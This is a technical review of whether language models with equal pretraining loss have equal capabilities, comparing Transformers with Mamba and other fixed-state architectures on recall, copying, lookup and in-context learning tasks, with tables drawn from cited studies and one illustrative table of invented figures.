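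For each combination of architecture, data and tokenizer, they fitted a loss-to-loss curve in the form of a shifted power law:

$$L_y\big(f_p^{N,D}\big) \approx K\,\Big(L_x\big(f_p^{N,D}\big) - E_{x|p}\Big)^{\kappa} + E_{y|p}$$

Here $f_p^{N,D}$ is a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens from the pretraining dataset $p$. $L_x$ and $L_y$ are its losses on two evaluation datasets, $x$ and $y$. The floor $E_{x|p}$ is the lowest loss on $x$ that this kind of model could reach by training on $p$ with unlimited parameters and tokens, and $E_{y|p}$ is the same for $y$. The constants $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted. If $\kappa$ is 1, the curve is a straight line with slope $K$. If $\kappa$ is 2, halving the gap between $L_x$ and its floor reduces the gap between $L_y$ and its floor to a quarter.

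The form follows from the usual scaling laws for loss. Suppose both losses depend on a single quantity $g$ that shrinks as parameters and training tokens increase, with $L_x - E_{x|p} = a\,g^{r}$ and $L_y - E_{y|p} = b\,g^{s}$. Eliminating $g$ gives a power law between the two distances, with exponent $\kappa = s/r$. Model size and the amount of training then affect the loss on $y$ only through the loss on $x$. The derivation doesn't require different architectures to have the same constants, so whether they do is an empirical question.

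Mayilvahanan and colleagues' baseline was a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They changed one setting, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the baseline's curve. They could not test every combination of data, tokenizer and architecture, so they compared curves that differed in only one of the three. They then measured the area between the fitted curves, in bits per byte, over the range from 0 to 2.

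| What changed from the baseline | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Length of training texts | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |

Since the range is 2 wide, an area of 0.22 means an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte, and an area of 0.02 means a gap of 0.01. Changing the data moved the curve about ten times as far as replacing Llama with Mamba. Changing the architecture had no more effect than changing the model size within one architecture, even though Llama uses full attention and Mamba uses a fixed-size state. The range extends down to zero, which no model reaches, so the areas are more useful for comparing the factors than as exact measurements.

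### Pairs with matched loss

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual Llama and Mamba models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The pairs below had 417 and 421 million parameters and the same loss on held-out text from their own training data. All figures are losses in nats, measured on the correct answer for the tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects. The last column averages these three tests and two others.

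| Training data | Model | Loss on that data | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
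| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

On HellaSwag, the two architectures are within 0.03 nats of each other in every pair. The averages are close for the models trained on The Pile and C4, two large general collections. Training data makes a much bigger difference than architecture, particularly on MMLU, where both architectures do more than 2 nats better after training on FineWeb-Edu.

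Some of the other gaps, however, are large enough to matter. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 nats lower than Llama's, and a slightly smaller pair showed a gap of 0.36 in the same direction. After training on C4, Llama's loss was lower. This reversal may be noise, since each figure comes from one model, or the effect of architecture on a particular test may depend on the training data. In either case, averaging over tests hides such differences.

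The models differed more consistently on ordinary text. In all four pairs trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, Llama's loss on The Pile was 0.08 to 0.17 nats lower than Mamba's, although the two models had nearly identical losses on their training data. This may be because The Pile contains more passages where copying from earlier text helps prediction, but the comparison is not enough to identify the cause.

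### How far the result reaches

The main study tested models on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, PIQA, COPA, WinoGrande, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA. These are all sets of short multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense, science or other general knowledge. The models answered without worked examples, so the result strongly supports the mildest version of the claim, which is about zero-shot performance. None of the tests requires a model to find a detail far back in a long text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the length of the training texts from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens, but they kept the same short questions.

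Measuring loss on the correct answer is another limitation. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge followed the fitted curve closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count this in favor of loss-to-loss curves, because they are informative before accuracy starts to change. But comparing two models that are both guessing cannot show that equal loss brings equal ability.

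They also see little reason to expect another architecture to change the result, because Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the main designs. This argument is less convincing now that many large models are hybrids or mixture-of-experts models, neither of which the study included. The paper's discussion mentions two possible exceptions. Some public Transformers fell off the expected curve, perhaps because they used the same parameters to embed input tokens and predict output tokens. Earlier work also found that gradually adding layers during training changes the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. The study leaves open whether Llama and Mamba reach similar losses through similar internal representations.

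Results on in-context learning also support the dominance of data. *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022) compares models trained on different collections of text. The models with the second- and third-lowest perplexity showed no ability to learn from examples in the prompt, while another with relatively high perplexity did relatively well without examples. Within a single training run, though, perplexity and in-context learning improved together. A curve from one run therefore can't be applied to a model trained on different data, even for the same capability.

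### From a finding to an assumption

Lourie and colleagues use the perplexity-capability correspondence, the idea that capabilities depend only on loss once the data is fixed, as the first step of a method for choosing architectures. If the idea holds, researchers can tune many small models, find the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, and scale it up without testing the capabilities of every design. This would be much cheaper, since training one model with a billion parameters costs as much as training about 65,000 models with 4 million.

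To check the method's assumption, Lourie and colleagues ran a case study comparing two placements of a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a stable scale. The older design puts them after each main step of computation, and the newer one before. The researchers plotted accuracy against loss for models of 4 to 134 million parameters on several tests easy enough for small models, including ARC-Easy, and both designs followed the same trend.

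This check is useful, but there was little reason to expect different capabilities at the same loss, because moving a normalization layer affects how well training goes, not how the model stores earlier text. Lourie and colleagues conclude more broadly that loss "fully captures capability" when the data stays the same, citing the comparison of Llama and Mamba, which measured loss on answers to short questions. This evidence makes it reasonable to adopt the working assumption that equal loss means equal capabilities for small changes to a Transformer. Checking this for a change from full attention to a fixed-size state would require including tasks that depend on the prompt.

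### Equal loss but different results after further training

Earlier experiments had found models with the same loss but different abilities, mostly after fine-tuning. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They trained models to fill in missing tokens until the loss was very close to that minimum. Then they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations.

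"Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream" describes three ways to change the accuracy of a classifier that uses a language model's representations while hardly changing the model's loss: training for longer after the loss has stopped falling, using a larger model, and adding a training objective designed to worsen performance on the classifier's task. With the third method, two Transformers with 235 million parameters had losses of 3.204 and 3.206, but accuracies of 49.2% and 42.3% on one task. A classifier that used the true probabilities directly, which give the minimum possible loss of 3.196, had an accuracy of 39.7%. A model can evidently learn more useful representations than its predictions alone would require.

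Flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, did predict the differences. Liu and colleagues measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. A smaller trace means a flatter solution. On another task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models of different sizes with nearly the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

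They also offer an explanation of why training tends to find flat solutions. Each step of training uses a small random sample of text, which makes the adjustments noisy. Text is unpredictable, so this noise continues even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. At that point the noise has a simple relation to the curvature:

$$\Sigma(\theta) = \nabla^2 L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, and the right-hand side is the Hessian. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. Liu and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps and under some conditions on the shape of the loss, this pushes the parameters toward flatter solutions among those with the same minimal loss.

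A toy language of matching brackets shows why a flatter solution might be more useful. A one-layer Transformer can fill in a missing bracket by counting how many more brackets open than close. It can also get every answer right by combining many random features. Both solutions have the minimum loss, but the counting solution is flatter and also works on strings in which the brackets don't match.

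It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. Du and colleagues object that these experiments were done very near the minimum possible loss, while large language models are still far from it. Their own models of different sizes did perform alike at equal loss, at least when tested through prompts. The experiments near the minimum are better evidence about further training.

### Architectures that lose their rank after fine-tuning

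Two large studies from Google found the same kind of exception on real text. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 Transformers that differed in size and shape (for instance, the number and width of their layers). Pretraining perplexity depended mostly on size and hardly at all on shape, but shape considerably affected performance after fine-tuning. A wide model with 12 layers had better perplexity than a narrower one with 32, but scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (76.5 against 79.9).

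Tay and colleagues accept that a general trend may appear across models ranging from tiny to very large, since a tiny model is unlikely to beat a huge one, whatever its shape. But they argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, and that loss can then favor the one that performs worse on tasks. The straight-line fit across public models has the same weakness, because neighboring models can differ by several points even when the overall correlation is strong.

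The second study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), covers architecture more directly. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues pretrained ten architectures on the same data, with the same tokenizer and number of steps, then fine-tuned them all on the same mixture of tasks. Several pairs of models had equal or nearly equal loss. The last column is SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a given passage.

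| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 81.5 | 89.5 |
| GLU-Transformer XL | 2.85 billion | 1.49 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| Transformer Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Lightweight convolution XL | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 64.1 | 72.9 |
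| Transformer Tiny | 16 million | 2.47 | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| Performer Small | 61 million | 2.44 | 51.1 | 31.1 |

The GLU-Transformer changes only the feed-forward layers, and it performs like a standard Transformer with the same loss. The other three architectures change how the model uses the rest of the text. The Funnel Transformer shortens the input as it passes through the layers, the convolutional model combines each token with its neighbors, and Performer uses an early form of linear attention. Each of these three does worse than a standard Transformer with about the same loss, despite having several times as many parameters.

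Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because one run can evidently be off by several points. The Large version of the GLU-Transformer had a loss 0.15 nats lower than the Base version but scored slightly lower on SuperGLUE, while the XL version scored more than 8 points higher. The Funnel Transformer's deficit, however, appears at every size. Its Large version, with a loss of 1.69, scored 67.1 on SuperGLUE, well below a Transformer Base with a loss of 1.75.

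These findings seem to contradict the close match between Llama and Mamba, possibly because the studies used different methods and models. Tay and colleagues fine-tuned their models and measured accuracy, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested theirs without further training and measured loss. The Google models also had a separate component for reading the input, unlike most current language models, and some of the weaker designs are no longer in use. Mamba was designed partly to overcome the limitations of earlier alternatives to attention, so it may not share Performer's weaknesses.

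The choice of task probably matters too. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutions do badly on SuperGLUE because many of its tasks require comparing two pieces of text within the input. The most extreme result in the table is Performer's on SQuAD, where the answer has to come from a passage. Performer scored less than half as much as a Transformer with slightly higher loss and about a quarter of the parameters. The short questions on which Llama and Mamba matched depend much less on a model's ability to look back at its prompt.

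## Controlled tests of recall, copying and in-context learning

Researchers compare how architectures use earlier text by giving models tasks whose answers appear only in the prompt. These experiments are the strongest evidence that models with the same loss can differ in capability. But few of them match loss exactly, so how strongly each result supports this depends on how close the models' losses were.

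### The tests

In associative recall, the prompt lists keys, each followed by its value, and ends with one of the keys. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) gives the example "c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 a", where the answer is 5. The model has to find the earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced multi-query associative recall, in which the model has to recall several values in one text. After the same four pairs, the text might continue with the keys a, c and b, for which the correct answers would be 5, 2 and 4. The model has to keep all the pairs because any of them could be needed later.

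In a copying test, the model receives a string, such as "q f m x b", followed by a marker, and has to repeat the string. Researchers usually count an answer as correct only if every token is right.

Phone-book lookup is closer to a practical task. The prompt contains many lines like "John Powell: 609-323-7777", then two sample questions with their answers, and finally a question about another name in the list. In the reversed version, the prompt gives the name in question before the list, so the model could ignore all the lines except the one with that name.

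Needle retrieval tests whether a model can find a fact hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. For example, the prompt might repeat one filler sentence hundreds of times, with a seven-digit number somewhere in the middle, and end by asking for that number. Harder versions hide several labeled numbers and ask for one of them.

Researchers can measure recall in ordinary text from a model's loss on repeated rare word pairs. If "Tim Rice" appears in an article and "Tim" appears again later, a model that can use the earlier text should give "Rice" a high probability. Researchers average the loss over the second words of such repeated pairs. They leave out pairs that were common in the training data, like "of the", because a model can predict those without the earlier text.

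The in-context learning score also uses ordinary text. It subtracts the loss early in a text from the loss late in it:

$$S = L_{\text{late}} - L_{\text{early}}$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 3.2 nats on the first half of a set of documents and 2.6 on the second half, while model B has losses of 3.0 and 2.8. Both average 2.9, but A's score is −0.6 and B's is −0.2, so A gains more from earlier text. A model can also improve its score by doing worse on the first half, so it is safer to look at the two losses separately.

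### Loss early and late in a text

The earliest of these results concerns the LSTM, an older design that, like Mamba, has a fixed-size memory. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers with the same number of parameters, trained on the same web pages with up to 1,024 tokens of context. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as the Transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones.

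The LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues tested matched Transformers on early tokens but did worse on later ones, so their average loss was higher. The experiment therefore shows where in the context the LSTMs' extra loss arises, but it does not compare the architectures at equal loss. A larger LSTM might match a Transformer's average loss, but if it still did worse on later tokens, it would have to do better on early ones.

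### How much of the loss gap comes from recall

To examine the gap in more detail, Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all on The Pile and with the same training software. Most of the models without attention were gated convolutions, which combine each token with earlier ones using filters and then scale the result. One of these, RWKV, is better known as a recurrent model with a fixed-size state.

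They divided the test tokens into two groups. The first, which made up 6.4% of all tokens, contained the second tokens of pairs that had already appeared in the same text but occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second contained the rest. The table gives the losses in nats for the models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
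|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| H3 | 2.34 | 1.57 | 2.40 |

The attention model and RWKV have similar overall losses, but on repeated rare pairs RWKV's loss is 0.65 nats higher (1.34 versus 0.69). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 26% and 50% for the correct token. RWKV is slightly better on the other tokens. The gap on repeated rare pairs adds only about 0.04 nats to RWKV's average loss because so few tokens are of this kind. For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed shifted the loss of their models by about 0.02 nats.

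To calculate how much of the gap between two models comes from recall, Arora and colleagues multiplied the difference on the rare pairs by their share of the text, $f$, and divided by the overall difference:

$$\text{share of gap} = \frac{f\,(L^{\text{other}}_{\text{rare}} - L^{\text{attention}}_{\text{rare}})}{L^{\text{other}} - L^{\text{attention}}}$$

On average, recall accounted for 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention. The difference persisted across a large range of model sizes. On the rare pairs, a 70-million-parameter attention model had a perplexity of 2.41, while a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model had a perplexity of 3.43.

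The grouping is approximate because some repeated pairs are predictable from their meaning, and the method misses recall that doesn't repeat the exact words. Still, the result resembles the invented copying example, in which a small advantage on ordinary tokens cancels a large deficit in copying.

Earlier tests were too easy to reveal the problem. They used a single query in a fixed position and fewer than 50 different tokens, and gated convolutions solved them perfectly. Arora and colleagues attribute the difficulty in real text to filters that stay the same for every input. The distance between two mentions of a name varies, so a filter that looks back exactly ten tokens helps only when the mentions are ten tokens apart. Arora and colleagues also prove that gated convolutions must get wider as the text gets longer in order to solve the multi-query task, whereas attention does not. The argument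 doesn't fully apply to Mamba, because its coefficients depend on the input.

### Copying and lookup with lower loss

For Mamba, the clearest evidence comes from Jelassi and colleagues, who tested their theorem about copying with experiments. They first trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained on strings of at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while a Transformer with a position signal designed for the task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

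They also checked how this Transformer copied strings. Its accuracy began to fall when a string contained the same sequence of five or more letters twice. This is what we would expect if the model found its place by matching the last few letters it wrote, as the theoretical construction does.

These models were trained only on copying, so they had no general pretraining loss to match. Jelassi and colleagues then compared public Pythia models, which are Transformers, with Mamba models of similar sizes, from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at each size.

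Even so, the smallest Pythia model was much better than the largest Mamba model at copying passages of web text. Shuffling the words made copying harder for both but hurt Mamba more. The largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly. In phone-book lookup, the smallest Pythia model overtook the largest Mamba model once the list had about 70 entries.

The models in this comparison don't have equal loss, but the mismatch makes the result stronger. The largest Mamba model had lower perplexity than a Transformer of the same size, and presumably a much larger advantage over one with a seventh of its parameters. A smaller Mamba model that matched the small Transformer's loss would be unlikely to do better at retrieval than the largest Mamba model.

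The results were less extreme when the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models answered questions from SQuAD, a natural-language reading test in which the answer appears in a given passage. The models did about equally well on short passages, but Mamba's score fell faster as the passages got longer.

Jelassi and colleagues also found a variant of the task on which Mamba did well. They gave models a short sequence of letters and a longer string containing it, and asked for the letters that followed the sequence in the string. When the short sequence came after the string, the model had to remember the whole string, and Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in training. When the short sequence came first, the model could ignore everything except the match and the letters after it. Mamba then generalized perfectly and did better than some of the Transformers.

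### Eight-billion-parameter models

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. At Nvidia, they trained a Transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a new Transformer and Mamba-2 model on 3.5 trillion tokens. Within each comparison, the models also shared a tokenizer and training settings. The researchers matched size and data but not loss, so any evidence that the models are similar has to come from their scores on short tests.

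The following scores are percentages for the models that trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The needle tests used texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Mamba-2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five short tests | 70.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, no worked examples | 47.3 | 45.7 |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 48.7 | 50.1 |
| One number hidden in repeated filler | 100 | 100 |
| One of several labeled numbers, easiest version | 40.3 | 99.5 |
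| One of several labeled numbers, hardest version | 5.5 | 58.0 |
| Several numbers requested | 49.1 | 95.1 |

Mamba-2 scored slightly higher than the Transformer on short tests. It matched the Transformer at finding one number in repeated filler, and scored 83 to the Transformer's 75.3 on a harder test with a single hidden fact. The large differences appeared when the text contained many similar items and the question came last. Two models can therefore do equally well on a simple needle test even if one is worse at retrieval.

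In phone-book lookup, the Transformer was almost always right for lists up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. The two fixed-memory models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens began making errors on lists of about 500 tokens. Even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 failed on lists longer than about 1,000 tokens. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so it had kept an imprecise record of the entry. Reversing the order of the prompt reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

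On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, the gap between the models depended heavily on the question format. Both had been trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. When given five worked examples and asked for the letter of one of four listed choices, the Transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the choices from the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, the scores were almost equal, at 39.2% for the Transformer and 38.2% for Mamba-2.

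They concluded that the models had the same knowledge, but that Mamba-2 had trouble matching the right choice to its letter. More training nearly closed this gap, as the table shows, but the phone-book gap remained. So more training may remove some differences between architectures but not others.

### Learning from examples

Retrieval is only one part of in-context learning. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can infer a rule from examples. In one task, each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a new linear formula, and the model had to predict the output for the next input. The formula was new each time, so the model couldn't memorize the answers and had to work out the formula from the examples.

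Mamba matched the Transformer at learning linear formulas and functions computed by a small neural network. It was worse at learning decision trees, which choose an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Mamba learned sparse parity, while the Transformer stayed at chance. In this task, each input was ten numbers that were either 1 or −1, and the model had to work out which two were multiplied to give the output. The Transformer succeeded at associative recall with 32 pairs, but Mamba could not retrieve the values accurately.

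Park and colleagues trained small models from scratch on each task, so there was no shared pretraining loss to match. Their results show that full attention isn't necessary for every form of in-context learning. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, likewise found that Mamba closely matched Transformers in learning simple functions and in language tasks. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified Mamba model needs about as many examples as a Transformer to learn a rule whose output depends on only one hidden direction in the input.

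These tasks may differ from phone-book lookup in how much the model has to keep. To learn a linear formula, it can update a running estimate after each example and then discard the example. A phone book can't be summarized this way, because every entry is independent and any of them may be needed.

Real tasks often mix the two. In the tests by Waleffe and colleagues, worked examples raised the Transformer's MMLU score by 4.4 points and Mamba-2's by 1.5. On TREC, where the prompt contains a long series of questions already sorted by type, the Transformer scored 68 and Mamba-2 scored 54. But those prompts averaged about 7,100 tokens, longer than the training texts of either model.

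### Mechanisms

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick et al., 2025) explains some of these differences by examining the models' internals. Each attention layer contains several heads, which process the earlier text independently. Bick and colleagues found that retrieval depends on two kinds of head working in sequence. A gather head condenses a segment of the prompt, such as one choice in a multiple-choice question, into a single token's representation. In a later layer, an aggregate head finds the relevant summary.

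State-space models learned a similar two-step process, but with smoother, less distinct patterns. This fits the MMLU result, since choosing a letter requires summarizing each choice and then comparing the summaries. A score on a knowledge test may therefore depend on a retrieval step that has little to do with knowledge.

Yarden and colleagues traced Mamba's failure on reversed phone books to the gates that control its memory. In Nvidia's Mamba-2 model, they found that an entry's relevance to the question took nearly ten layers to become clear in the model's representation of the entry, but only one or two if the word "target" marked it. The gates reflected that relevance several layers later.

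They then copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from a run with the marker into one without it, which raised accuracy nearly to the level of the marked prompt. Artificially increasing those values made retrieval almost perfect. So the model had enough memory to hold the answer but didn't reliably store it.

Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, offer an explanation based on training. They studied tasks that a model can partly solve by memorizing but fully solve only by reading the prompt. For example, each prompt might contain nearly the same phone book, with a few random changes. A model could memorize the usual numbers and be right most of the time, or it could learn to look up the number in the current list.

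In their simplified version of Mamba, strong gating makes old information fade quickly. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of an entry's signal that survives until the question, $P$ the number of different entries, and $\epsilon$ the chance that the prompt changes an entry's two-valued label. At the start of training, the two solutions grow at relative rates of

$$\frac{\text{retrieval}}{\text{memorization}} = \frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

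With 500 entries and a 10% chance of a change, retrieval grows about 69 times as fast as memorization if half the signal survives. If only 1% survives, memorization grows about 16 times as fast as retrieval. The model eventually learns to retrieve, but $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with distance, so the delay can grow exponentially too.

Larger experiments showed the same pattern. Models read up to 512 pairs in which each value had eight tokens, and each value token had a 10% chance of being changed. A model that only memorized the usual values would get all eight tokens right $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. Mamba models with weak gating reached perfect accuracy, while those with the strongest gating never did better than memorization during the experiment.

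This suggests one way models with similar loss could have different capabilities. Memorization and retrieval both lower the loss on the training text, so one model may rely more on facts in its parameters and another more on its prompt. They would differ most when the prompt contradicts what they learned in training or contains something new.

Tong and colleagues also tested tool use, in which a model reads descriptions of available tools and writes a call to the right one. They pretrained a 2-billion-parameter Transformer and 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba models on 300 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them with up to 24 tools in the prompt. Mamba models with weaker gating were moderately more accurate and called nonexistent tools less often. With more than 24 tools, the Mamba models' performance declined less than the Transformer's.

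### Recall and loss in recent experiments

Transformers' advantage in retrieval can depend on details such as how they represent position. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 to 160 million parameters to find a pair of tokens in a string and output the three that followed it. Transformers with the usual rotary position signals learned faster than Mamba models, and increasing Mamba's memory narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But Transformers without a position signal needed about as much data as Mamba. On strings longer than those in training, Mamba-2 did better than the Transformer with rotary signals.

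In a second task, the model had to report a token's position in the string. Transformers did better than both Mamba and hybrids, even though hybrids had learned the first task fastest. As in the copying experiments, the models were trained directly on the tasks, so there was no language-modeling loss to match.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) compared recall and loss in models trained on ordinary text. Its design, LEMA, replaces the weighted average in attention with a dictionary lookup, in which each query retrieves only the value stored under the most recent key that matches it exactly. LEMA's memory can grow, unlike Gated DeltaNet's.

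Brösamle trained models with up to 834 million parameters on educational web pages and measured their loss on rare pairs repeated at different distances from the first mention. He then replaced the earlier mention with random tokens to see how much it had helped. At the longest distances, the earlier mention lowered LEMA's loss by 2.1 nats and Gated DeltaNet's by only 0.7, but Gated DeltaNet did better than LEMA at short distances. The standard Transformer did well at all distances. It also almost always found a number hidden in repeated filler up to 16,000 tokens long, while Gated DeltaNet failed on long texts.

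LEMA had a much higher overall loss than the standard Transformer and only matched Transformers with slightly more than half as many parameters, so the comparison between architectures isn't at matched loss. A comparison within LEMA is more informative and shows that loss and recall can move in opposite directions. Training a 77-million-parameter LEMA model on five times as much text lowered its overall loss but made its recall of rare pairs worse at every distance. Brösamle counts this among the problems of his new training method, so it may not happen with standard Transformers.

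Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, found that better recall did not always come with lower loss. Two new state-space designs did better than three generations of Mamba on the hardest version of a recall task with keys several tokens long. In language models with about 500 million parameters, the same designs had lower loss than Mamba 1 and 2 but slightly higher loss than Mamba 3. This evidence is weaker because Rochau trained each language model only once and measured recall in separate, smaller models.

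### Could better training remove the gap?

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, object that fixed-state models may do badly in these tests because researchers train them with unsuitable settings. Earlier work had credited most of Mamba's recall to its short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. According to Boesch and Wee's summary, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a better learning rate can restore much of Mamba's recall even without the convolution.

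The objection applies to some of the evidence above. Waleffe and colleagues, for example, used identical settings for the Transformer and Mamba models, after smaller experiments had suggested that similar settings suited both. Even if those settings were fair for comparing average loss, they might not be the best ones for recall.

Boesch and Wee repeated the learning-rate test with tiny models that had to recall values from lists of 32 pairs. A higher learning rate raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet without a convolution from 52% to 87%. It barely helped Mamba-2 without a convolution, which reached 17% at best. Under the original settings, adding the convolution raised Gated DeltaNet to 98% and Mamba-2 to 59%. With both the convolution and better tuning, Gated DeltaNet reached almost 100%. Researchers who compare a model that has the convolution with one that lacks it can therefore mistake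 the convolution's effect for a property of the memory.

The same paper's results with a training schedule that varies the distance between list and question are even stronger evidence in favor of fixed-state models. Seven of ten runs succeeded with the schedule, compared with one of ten without it. On longer texts of 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the schedule increased the distance at fixed times, but all six succeeded when it increased the distance only after the model was accurate.

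Transformers can need such help too. In Brösamle's associative recall task, standard Transformers failed to learn long lists when training started with them, and succeeded only when list length increased gradually. An architecture's failure under one training procedure is therefore weak evidence about what it can learn.

Some of the gap remains after these corrections. No schedule can overcome the memory limit once a text contains more independent information than the state can hold. Better tuning doesn't close the whole gap at smaller scales either, since Pantazopoulos and colleagues tried several learning rates for each model and Mamba still needed more data than a standard Transformer. Nobody has yet shown that the schedule from the tiny models works in pretraining on ordinary text, where the developer doesn't control how far apart related words are. With the usual training, the phone-book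 gap persisted at 8 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens.

If the objection is correct and the right schedule can give a fixed-state model good recall with almost no increase in loss, then recall depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Loss would still not determine capability, because two models could have the same loss and different recall. But developers might be able to fix the weaker model without redesigning it.

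### Why short tests show the same curve

These results don't contradict the finding that Llama and Mamba have almost the same loss-to-loss curves, because those curves are based on short questions that require little retrieval. The 8-billion-parameter models in the Nvidia comparison were also nearly equal on such short questions, although one of them could not use a phone book longer than about 1,000 tokens.

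The scoring method also matters. The fitted curves used the probability of the correct answer, so the model didn't have to match an answer to a letter. When Waleffe and colleagues compared the probabilities of full answers without listing the choices, a 17-point difference on MMLU almost disappeared. Researchers who used only the letter format could have mistaken a retrieval problem for missing knowledge, but they would have found almost no gap if they had scored only full answers.

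Weaker recall also has little effect on average loss. In Arora and colleagues' models, RWKV's weaker recall added only about 0.04 nats. Llama and Mamba differed by 0.08 to 0.17 nats on The Pile after they had reached equal loss on other data, so weaker recall would account for no more than half of that difference. This is only a rough estimate because the two comparisons used different models, but if it is about right, the architectures must also differ in how they predict other kinds of text.

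## Controlled tests of knowledge and reasoning

Fixed-state models differ from Transformers in how they store earlier text. Other designs keep full attention but change how the model uses its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many parameters but uses only a few for each token, while a looped model has few and uses them several times. Storing facts takes parameters and reasoning takes computation, so at the same loss, a mixture-of-experts model might know more facts and a looped model might reason better.

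### Equal loss, equal compute and equal size

Studies of this trade-off often seem to disagree because they match models on different quantities. The table uses invented figures to compare a mixture-of-experts model with three dense models, which are standard Transformers that use all their parameters for every token. All four are trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their active parameters.

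| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Loss | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1 billion | 8 billion | 2.4 | 30% | 22% |
| Dense, equal compute | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2.6 | 20% | 18% |
| Dense, equal loss | 3 billion | 3 billion | 2.4 | 26% | 22% |
| Dense, equal size | 8 billion | 8 billion | 2.2 | 30% | 28% |

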